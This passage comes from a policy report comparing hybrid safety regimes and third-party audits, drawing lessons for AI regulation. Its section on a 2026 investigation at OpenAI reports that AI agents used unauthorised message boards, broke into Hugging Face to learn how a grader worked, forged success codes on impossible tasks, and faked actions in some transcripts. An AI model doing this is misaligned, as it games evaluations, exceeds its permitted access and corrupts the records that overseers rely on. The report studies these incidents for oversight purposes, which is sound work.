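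The 80 flights also differed in more than fatigue management, since the FRMS flights both exceeded the standard limits and had extra precautions. The precautions may have made up for the extra hours, or the extra hours may have mattered little, perhaps because a longer flight gives pilots more time to sleep. To find out which, researchers would need to compare flights of the same length with and without an FRMS.

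A study of this size is too small to measure accident risk. By the rule of three, even 80 flights without an accident would only rule out an accident rate above about 1 in 27, which is far too high for any airline to operate with. The result is decent evidence that these particular long flights didn't leave pilots more tired than flights within the legal limits, but it is very weak evidence about crashes.

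### The missing comparison

Sprajcer and colleagues found 34 documents on limiting hours of work, none of which compared prescriptive with risk-based systems. The documents give good reason to think that limits reduce fatigue to some degree. But they contain no direct evidence on whether truck drivers would have fewer crashes under an FRMS than under an 11-hour driving limit.

Companies often adopt an FRMS to do what the fixed limits forbid, which makes the two systems hard to compare. The flight from Chicago to Auckland, for example, takes longer than the standard limits allow, so there is no equivalent flight under those limits. Researchers could instead study work that is lawful under both systems, such as regional night flights. They could randomly assign some crew bases to an FRMS, leave the others on fixed limits, and compare errors and near misses, which are common enough to count.

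Sprajcer and colleagues expected definitive evidence to take another five to ten years. Some newer work has added detail but has not supplied that evidence. Signal and colleagues studied one route in unusual depth, but had no comparison group under fixed limits. There is even less evidence from shipping. *Seafarer fatigue*, a systematic review, found some support for protecting sleep and reducing workload, but describes integrated FRMSs as largely conceptual until someone evaluates them on working ships.

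### What has to be in place

An FRMS depends on workers reporting that they are tired. At Delta, pilots who feel too fatigued to fly must remove themselves from duty and file a report, which can be reviewed without their name if they choose. The airline acknowledges every report and regularly tells pilots what it has learned. If workers expect punishment or lost pay, they will probably keep quiet, and a company whose staff are afraid to report could then record less fatigue than one whose staff are rested. Gander, Hartley and colleagues list payment by the trip among the factors that affect fatigue, and expect insecure employment to make an FRMS harder to run.

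Managers then have to act on the reports, which may mean hiring more people or dropping a profitable schedule. Canada's transport accident investigator says that effective fatigue management needs "profound changes in attitudes and behaviours" among both managers and operating staff (TSB, 2026). The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a federation of unions, surveyed crews and their representatives at 46 airlines in 25 countries. Its *Study of ICAO SARP Annex 6, Part 1 Fatigue Prevention Measures* reports low confidence in reporting systems and a particular weakness in turning reports into corrective action. The federation has an interest in stricter rules, and its respondents may not be typical, but the system depends on their reports.

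The regulator must also be able to judge what the company submits. The FAA could question Delta's evidence because it had scientific advisers who understood sleep and statistics. A regulator without such advisers might have accepted the first version. ICAO advises countries not to offer an FRMS unless they already have sound duty-time limits and inspectors who can enforce them, and warns that poor oversight could reverse the safety benefits.

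### A way to justify longer hours?

The main objection is that a company could use an FRMS to get permission for longer hours and then neglect the precautions meant to make them safe. Airlines have a motive to do this, because they openly value the flexibility. IATA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)* lists more efficient operations among the benefits, alongside fewer accidents. Sprajcer and colleagues, who favour the approach, warn that it could become accidental deregulation at small companies without the resources to run it, and that weak inspection could make cheating rational. In interviews by Fourie and colleagues, two of the 12 organisations saw potential for abuse.

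Supporters reply that a company must still show that its plan is at least as safe as the standard limits, keep collecting data, and accept a maximum that the regulator approves. They add that fixed limits also allow exhausting work, and that a company that stays within them may have no reason to find out how tired its staff are. This reply is good where the regulator is as demanding as the FAA was with Delta, but much weaker where inspectors only check that an FRMS manual exists.

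The baseline for comparing rosters also matters. If a regulator allowed each new roster to reduce crews' sleep by up to 30 minutes compared with the last approved one, four approvals could reduce it by two hours, although every roster had passed its test. ICAO's guidance avoids this by using the prescriptive limits as the baseline for every FRMS. A country that abolished its limits would no longer have that fixed baseline.

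Most of the problems documented so far involve systems that worked poorly, which doesn't prove that a company used one as cover. ITF reports that Australia has no prescriptive fatigue rules and relies on in-house systems, which cabin crew often describe as ineffective. ITF's claim seems to apply only to cabin crew, since Signal and colleagues refer to prescriptive limits in Australia that operators can seek approval to depart from. Sprajcer and colleagues report that places that moved quickly to a purely outcome-based approach often found it less successful than they had hoped. Companies liked the flexibility but complained about the cost, the lack of guidance and inconsistent treatment by inspectors.

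The FAA has not relied on an FRMS alone for its own staff. *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (Flynn-Evans, 2025) describes the agency's request that independent experts review fatigue among air traffic controllers. After making that request, the FAA announced longer rest periods in April 2024, and it later agreed with the controllers' union to expand its FRMS as well. Robards reports that the agreement gives controllers 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, whatever a fatigue model predicts.

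## Combined regimes with measured reductions in harm

The FAA combines fixed rest periods for its controllers with a programme for managing fatigue. Few such combined regimes have good evidence behind them. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) found that safety regimes often mix types of rule, but that systematic research on which types work, and under what conditions, is lacking.

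To count as evidence here, a regime must combine at least two of three elements: fixed limits, firms' own plans and measured results. Someone must also have compared harm with and without the regime, or with and without one of its parts.

How researchers made the comparison matters as much as the result. Randomised studies are the best evidence, followed by natural experiments, where some places adopt a rule and similar places don't. Before-and-after studies with no comparison group are the weakest.

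A before-and-after study of safety inspections can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 workplaces each average five injuries a year, with only chance variation from year to year. In any given year, about 32 will have ten or more injuries. If inspectors visit those 32, injuries there will fall by about half the next year, even if the visits have no effect.

### Fatigue rules without accident data

Airlines in the EU must keep within duty-time limits and, on some duties, also manage crew fatigue. The fatigue requirement originally covered only night duties longer than ten hours. Roelen and colleagues describe how the EU extended it to all night and late-arrival duties after the first flight-time study. An airline that plans an eight-hour night duty must now manage the crew's fatigue, even though the duty is well within the legal limit.

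That change fits the evidence on sleepiness, but no before-and-after study has tested it. The second study looked at other kinds of duty, so it can't show whether crews on night flights became less tired once the requirement covered them.

Neither study measured accidents. Roelen and colleagues suggest classifying fatigue with the kind of probability and severity table that airlines use for other hazards. They replace severity with sleepiness ratings, so that a rating of 7 to 8 counts as "hazardous" and 8 to 9 as "catastrophic". This could help an airline decide which rosters to fix first. But in aviation "catastrophic" normally describes a crash with many deaths, and nearly all flights with a very sleepy pilot land safely, so a sleepiness rating with that label still doesn't measure accident risk.

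There is some indirect evidence that one precaution, controlled rest (a short nap in the cockpit), works. Pilots who had napped were highly fatigued at the top of descent about as often as pilots on matched duties who had not. Roelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the naps helped, presumably because pilots who nap are more tired to begin with. The two groups did differ in high fatigue over the whole duty, which is consistent with that reading. But the pilots chose when to nap, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than a trial.

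Australia's rules for heavy vehicle drivers set tiered limits on working hours. In the version that Australian states introduced in 2008, a driver on standard hours could work up to 12 hours in any 24. Drivers could work up to 14 if their company had basic accreditation for managing fatigue, and a company with advanced accreditation could propose its own limits for approval. Sprajcer and colleagues cite the scheme as a hybrid model but give no crash figures for it.

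Crash rates alone wouldn't show whether the upper tiers make companies safer, because companies choose their tier. Those that seek accreditation may be larger and better run, which would make the upper tiers look safer than they are. They may also have the longest routes, which would have the opposite effect. A useful study would follow companies as they moved between tiers and compare them with similar companies that didn't move.

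Sprajcer and colleagues propose a two-track system for employers in general. A firm could accept fairly tight limits on hours and do little else, or it could get more freedom by running a full fatigue risk management system. The limits would cover breaks within a shift, shift length, the gap between shifts, total hours over a week or month, and the longer break between runs of shifts.

Each of the five would have a lower and an upper threshold. For shift length, the nominal thresholds are 8 and 12 hours. A roster within the lower threshold on all five is in the green zone, and the firm needs no extra precautions. If the roster crosses any lower threshold, for example with a ten-hour shift, it enters the yellow zone and the firm has to offset the added risk. A 13-hour shift would put it in the red zone, where precautions probably can't make up for the hours.

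Some existing limits on working hours are plainly too loose, and remain because of precedent or industry pressure. Sprajcer and colleagues point out that having two tracks would make it politically easier for a regulator to tighten these limits, because firms that need longer hours would have another lawful option. The proposal would also spare small firms the cost of a system they can't run well.

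Its weak point is the green zone. A seven-hour shift that ends at 05:00 is short enough to count as green on length, but in the first EU study, crews reported high fatigue about twice as often on night duties of ten hours or less as on day duties. A regulator could address this with a much lower threshold for night work. Otherwise, the simple track would have the same weakness on night work as the duty-time limits.

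None of the three fatigue designs has the accident data needed to show that it reduces harm. The evidence on the EU rules consists of measurements of sleepiness. The Australian tiers have been in use for years, but Sprajcer and colleagues could cite no good published comparison of crashes. The two-track system is still a proposal.

### Inspections by lottery

The best evidence comes from workplace safety in California. The state sets fixed safety standards and, since 1991, has also required employers to keep a written injury-prevention programme. Its regulator, Cal/OSHA, can fine firms that break either kind of rule. From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which gave researchers something close to a clinical trial.

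Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that the regulator hadn't chosen, matching each pair by industry and region. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. The 95% intervals, converted from what appears to be a logarithmic scale, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

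Costs fell proportionally more than the number of injuries did, which may mean inspections were especially good at preventing serious injuries. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could also be partly due to chance.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers had counted compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and tell firms to fill them, so an inspection can raise the recorded injury rate while making the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, after which the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Inspections don't have the same effect on firms' incentives to record compensation claims.

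The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss remains possible.

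The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state, and some of its larger financial claims are shaky. Compensation costs averaged about $25,000 a year per firm, so a 26% cut saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's estimate that each inspection saves employers and insurers $98,000 to $197,000 also includes $2 to $5 of indirect costs for every dollar of direct costs, a ratio that comes from a survey of business executives.

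The lottery measured only the effect of a visit, because the controls also had to follow the standards, keep the written programmes and expect that an inspector might come one day. The whole regime may therefore have a considerably larger effect than the 9.4% measured. Levine notes that a visit could work because the firm corrects a violation, learns something from the inspector, or pays more attention to safety afterwards. The study can't separate these explanations.

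A larger federal study found a smaller effect. It covered an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate. For many of these workplaces, a lottery decided which ones were inspected in a given year. This regime also combines two approaches, because workplaces had to meet fixed standards but their measured injury rates determined whether they were eligible for inspection under the programme.

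Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Random selection for inspection cut injuries that kept people off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, and the estimated reduction for those was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. Neither estimate quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.07).

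Inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery within the next three years, which also diluted the comparison. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The number of injuries prevented is three times the earlier count, partly because of the longer period and probably partly because of how the researchers allowed for inspections in the control group.

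The 3% figure deserves some extra weight because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. But it is probably too low an estimate of a visit's effect, because of the dilution and because the study used OSHA's own injury data, which may have become more complete after a visit. A range of 4% to 9% seems fair. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA would spend between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what the firms spent.

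Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A regulator can test a trigger this way only if it counts the harm, and nobody has yet done so for the compute thresholds in AI law.

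### Pollution plans that firms didn't have to follow

In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated a compromise, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006).

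Under the act, a firm has to trace how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan to use less of them, and report on its planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the plan meets the legal criteria, but the firm doesn't have to carry the plan out or reach any target. In this respect the act is weaker than California's SB 53, which requires a large AI developer to comply with its own framework.

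Such a law can reduce pollution because looking for savings costs money, and a firm may not do it unless required. Suppose a search would take $10,000 of staff time, and the manager expects it to find changes worth $8,000. A sensible manager won't search. Once the law requires the search, the firm has to spend the $10,000 anyway, and it gains by making any change that pays for itself. It still has no new reason to make a change that costs more than it saves.

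Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this kind. In a natural experiment, Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws had larger falls in their total releases of toxic chemicals and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. All the plants were already subject to federal pollution rules and had to report their releases publicly if they used enough of the listed chemicals. The planning laws therefore added a management duty to a system that already had fixed limits and a published measurement of releases.

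In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report, from an earlier presentation of Bennear's work, that plants under the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere.

A second group of researchers reached a similar conclusion. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates that the state programmes reduced releases by 11.5% to 12.4%. The estimated reduction was about 24% in states that adopted the programmes early and 5% in those that adopted them late. A later version, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years.

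The evidence that plans reduce harm is much stronger than the evidence that they keep reducing it. A firm will usually make the cheapest reductions under its first plan, and by its third, having fixed its leaks and switched to a safer solvent, it may have little left to find. The benefit would then be a one-off drop, and plants elsewhere could catch up as the same ideas spread. An average difference between states, like Bennear's, doesn't rule this out. The larger effect in states that adopted early could mean that plans become more effective over time, but those states may simply have had more active regulators or dirtier plants.

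*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* compared plants' releases before and after they carried out projects to reduce pollution at the source. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year, but projects to improve inventory control had no detectable effect. Two plants could therefore list the same number of projects in their plans and get very different results.

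Bennear's study relies on releases that plants report themselves, which is a more serious weakness than anything in the California study. Suppose a plant has to report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds of a chemical a year. If it cuts its use from 11,000 pounds to 9,900, its actual releases might fall from 2,000 pounds to 1,800, but its reported releases would fall to zero. Bennear checked whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which helps detect this problem. Pounds also measure harm imperfectly, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

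*Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, Bui's study of printed circuit board factories, found that toxic releases fell more in states with state-wide reduction targets, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing them. This suggests that a public goal can have some influence, though states that set goals probably differed from the others in other ways too.

### Salmonella limits in meat plants

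US meat safety rules combine required planning, fixed rules and measured results. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant it inspected to write and follow a hazard plan. Each plant must identify the steps where contamination could occur, such as chilling a carcass, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses food safety as one of its three main examples of rules that make firms plan. The department also kept its fixed sanitation rules and its inspectors, and began testing raw meat for Salmonella to measure results.

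For chickens, inspectors took 51 samples from a plant, which passed if no more than 12 were positive. The standard was meant to hold plants to the national average before the rule, when about 20% of samples were positive. A plant with a true rate of 20% would pass about four times in five, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass about one time in five, so a single pass was only moderate evidence that a plant met the standard.

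The share of chicken samples with Salmonella fell from about 20% before the rule to roughly 10% in its first years, but climbed back to about 16% by 2005. The department then said it would monitor plants with poor results more closely, and in 2008 it began to publish their names. The share that year was about 7%.

This is before-and-after evidence, because the rule covered the whole country and left no comparison group. The department also chose its later samples to check individual plants rather than to estimate a national rate. The rule and the later publicity probably both helped, since the falls were large and came at the right times, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

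Although there was less Salmonella on meat, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2011 that the rate of Salmonella infections in the US hadn't fallen in 15 years. People also catch it from eggs, vegetables and pets, so meat may have become safer while other sources got worse. Still, this regime measures Salmonella on meat, which is also a proxy for harm.

The regime also lost part of its penalty. Supreme Beef, a Texas beef grinder, repeatedly failed the Salmonella tests, and the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't do this based on the tests alone, because the bacteria might already have been in the meat the company bought. The ruling makes some sense as a matter of fairness, but it meant that a plant could fail the test that most directly measured contamination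 and stay open if its sanitation was otherwise in order.

### Why offshore safety cases are hard to judge

In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain responded by requiring the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. This requirement is one of the best-known models for regulating rare disasters, and people who work on AI safety often cite it.

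No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since the rules took effect in 1993. As with AI catastrophes, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the rules work. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, the chance of going 33 years without one would be about 27%, even if safety cases did nothing. Smaller events, such as gas leaks, are frequent enough to show a trend. But the rules applied to every installation at once, which left no comparison group, and operators were also replacing equipment and changing their practices after Piper Alpha. A fall in leaks would therefore not show how much the safety cases contributed.

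More data are available for chemical plants on land. Coglianese and Nash describe Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 US chemical facilities. It found that economic, regulatory and community factors all influenced accident and injury rates. Such data could help researchers compare different rules, but the analysis didn't isolate the effect of the facilities' planning duty.

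### Programmes that achieved little

In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the metal-finishing industry launched the Strategic Goals Program. Firms still had to meet the ordinary pollution limits, and those that joined also agreed to improve their management and pursue ambitious numerical goals. On paper, the program combined a fixed minimum, a management element and a measured result.

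About 300 firms joined and reported clear reductions in pollution, but they measured these from 1992, six years before the programme began. If a firm's pollution fell from 100 units in 1992 to 60 in 1998 and 55 in 2002, it could report a 45% reduction, even though only 5 of those 45 units came after the programme began. Coglianese and Nash report that the legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston found many of the gains had come before the launch, and judged the programme's effect to be limited at best. The programme did spread information about preventing pollution, but it attracted only a small share of the industry.

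The EPA had more success with the Charles River in Boston, where it set a public goal for cleaner water. Water quality improved significantly, and the economists Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson attributed much of the improvement to inspections and enforcement actions that followed the goal. The target mattered partly because the agency used it to decide where to enforce the law.

Management systems can also improve the paperwork more than the outcome. Coglianese and Nash cite a study of British industrial sites in which those with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most of the other studies they cite are more favourable, and several link the systems to lower toxic emissions. But some of these rely on managers' own accounts of how well their plants perform,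 and firms that choose to adopt a system may care more about pollution anyway.

Voluntary schemes can look successful even when they do nothing. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognize workplaces with good safety management, and their members have injury rates far below average. Levine points out that a firm needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the recommended methods, and the methods have no effect. After two years, some firms will have fewer injuries by chance, and only those can join. The members' records will then show both a low injury rate and a recent improvement.

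### What the cases have in common

| Regime | Fixed minimum | Firm's own plan | Measured result | Inspection | Penalty | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU airline fatigue rules | Hours and rest | Yes, for night and late duties | Sleepiness, in studies only | National regulators | Yes | No accident comparison |
| Australian heavy-vehicle tiers | Hours and rest | In the upper tiers | None set | Yes | Yes | No crash comparison |
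| California workplace safety | Safety standards | Written injury programme | None set | Random visits | Fines | 9.4% fewer injuries (randomised) |
| Federal workplace safety | Safety standards | For some hazards | Injury rate, used to select sites | Partly random visits | Fines | About 4% to 9% fewer serious injuries per visit (randomised) |
| State pollution planning | Existing pollution limits | Yes, but no duty to follow it in Massachusetts | Published releases | Certified planner in Massachusetts | None there for ignoring the plan | About 12% lower releases in one study (natural experiment) |
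| US meat safety | Sanitation rules | Hazard plan | Salmonella tests | Daily | Weaker after 2001 | Contamination fell, rose and fell again (before and after) |
| British offshore safety cases | Some | Safety case | None set | Yes | Yes | No fair comparison |
| Strategic Goals Program | Existing pollution limits | Voluntary | Voluntary goals | Ordinary inspections only | None for missing goals | Limited at best |

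The four regimes with measured reductions in harm were all mandatory, and all had a fixed minimum that applied whatever the firm's plan contained. Each also involved someone from outside the firm: an inspector at the workplace, an official taking samples of meat, or, in Massachusetts, a certified planner.

Penalties are a less consistent feature of these regimes. They backed the workplace inspections, but the Massachusetts law had none for firms that ignored their plans. The Strategic Goals Program failed even though it had a fixed minimum, a management element and numerical goals, so those three together don't guarantee success. It may have failed because it was voluntary, because missing a goal had no consequences, or because metal finishers had already made the easy improvements.

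Eight cases are too few to show which element matters most. Five elements that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and these regimes also differ in industry, decade and type of harm. Only the inspection studies varied a single element at random, and they show that inspections help where fixed standards already exist. The pollution studies likewise measured what planning added to existing limits. None of the studies tested whether inspections or plans would work without a fixed minimum.

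## Who checks the documents

The workplace, pollution and food safety rules that reduced harm all brought in someone from outside the firm. But an outsider's report can be strong evidence or almost worthless, because a clean report is informative only if its author would have reported a problem had there been one. That depends on who chose and paid the author and what the firm let them see.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

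The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system, where they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and left the other 240 in the usual system. Technicians also repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in the reformed system. In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings showed that their own were accurate.

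Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

The regulator could learn very little from those reports. Out of 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only 7. Even if all 7 were real violators, so were 52 of the 93 plants with a clean report. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

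Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. That figure covers several pollutants. If particulate reports improved by as much, the number of violators with a clean report would fall from 52 to about 10, and only about 20% of plants with a clean report would be breaking the limit. The regulator could then learn far more from the same signed form. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the reformed one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

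The researchers also measured the pollution itself and found that plants in the reformed system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

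The effect on pollution was much smaller than the effect on false reports, but it is the more important result. Few studies of audits measure both the paperwork and the harm, and this one did so in a randomized experiment. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together.

Gujarat also had a numerical limit and a measurement that a second technician could repeat at the same chimney. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. An auditor could rerun a benchmark, or check the logs to see whether a safety filter was on. The auditor would find it much harder to repeat a judgement such as OpenAI's that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

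### Four levels of assurance

An AI auditor with no financial conflict could still be misled if they see only what the developer chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors get secure access to staff and to non-public information, including the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

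At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, the auditor would accept even less without checking, and at AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

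At the levels now possible, an auditor can't rule out that a determined company has fooled them. In Gujarat, by contrast, a technician with a probe could catch a false reading without the plant's help.

Developers have good reasons to protect some of this information, since a stolen training method could help a competitor or a hostile government. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, people might still cite an audit of a model's safeguards months after the developer had replaced them.

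They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer, in either direction. They are less definite about who should pay auditors. They say alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring, but their main recommendations don't choose one. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which is the closest the proposal comes to Gujarat's back-checks. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, though that doesn't weaken the argument for access.

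### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

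On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how the other agents had behaved. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped somewhat, so the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total.

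The investigators then tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor who accepted the company's selection couldn't have known whether it was complete.

The extra data led the investigators to revise their report substantially. The agents had seemed to be looking for the answers to OpenAI's hacking test, but the transcripts suggested that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove success, but they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators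 could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, all on a small scale. This matters for any audit that relies on logs, because the system under investigation may have written part of the record. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They warn that it made errors, that they took a while to notice some of them, and that they have probably missed others.

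OpenAI chose the period the report covers, June 26 to July 13. But by its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. These covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate. The report is therefore strong evidence about the agents but provides little about OpenAI's precautions, which are central to California's lawsuit.

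The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could read what it had done but couldn't test whether it would do something worse in another setting. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data in such cases.

OpenAI paid no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. That seems a minor concern, since the credits were used for the analysis. METR's reliance on developers for access is a bigger concern. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission shows that an auditor can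 have a reason to go easy on a company that pays it nothing.

### Evidence the public can't see

OpenAI limited the questions but redacted nothing the investigators thought important, apart from omissions noted in the report. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic gave it broad access but redacted most of the key evidence.

Access to data on unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with data only on Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models made this argument much harder to defend. Adding recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

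Readers can see the benchmark analysis in the assessment, including its wide margins of error, but not METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted. They can't fully check METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the recent increase, because some of the evidence for it is secret. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

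METR had negotiated some protection against misleading omissions. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers give less weight to conclusions that rest on hidden evidence, which they would otherwise trust too much.

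*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome METR's finding of rapid progress, so that finding alone doesn't prove that METR would publish something that hurt Anthropic. METR's criticism of the company's August risk report, published the same day, is better evidence of its independence.

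Anthropic widened METR's access in mid-October, during the assessment. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A company can keep information from competitors and still give it to the state. In Gujarat, the regulator received the auditors' readings even though the public did not. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted audit report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Either step would largely address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

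### California's independent verification organisations

California has begun to create an official class of AI auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text calls these auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law's framework the first in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the law firm WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia (*California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

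The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organisations qualify. It has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria, which must take account of technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for example over false statements in an audit report.

The developer can choose its IVO and pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This condition rules out the crudest kind of corruption, but it wouldn't have fixed the problem in Gujarat, because an auditor on a flat fee still knows that a client who dislikes this year's report can hire someone else next year.

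SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. An early version of the bill would have given developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the attorney general would have licensed the private bodies, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

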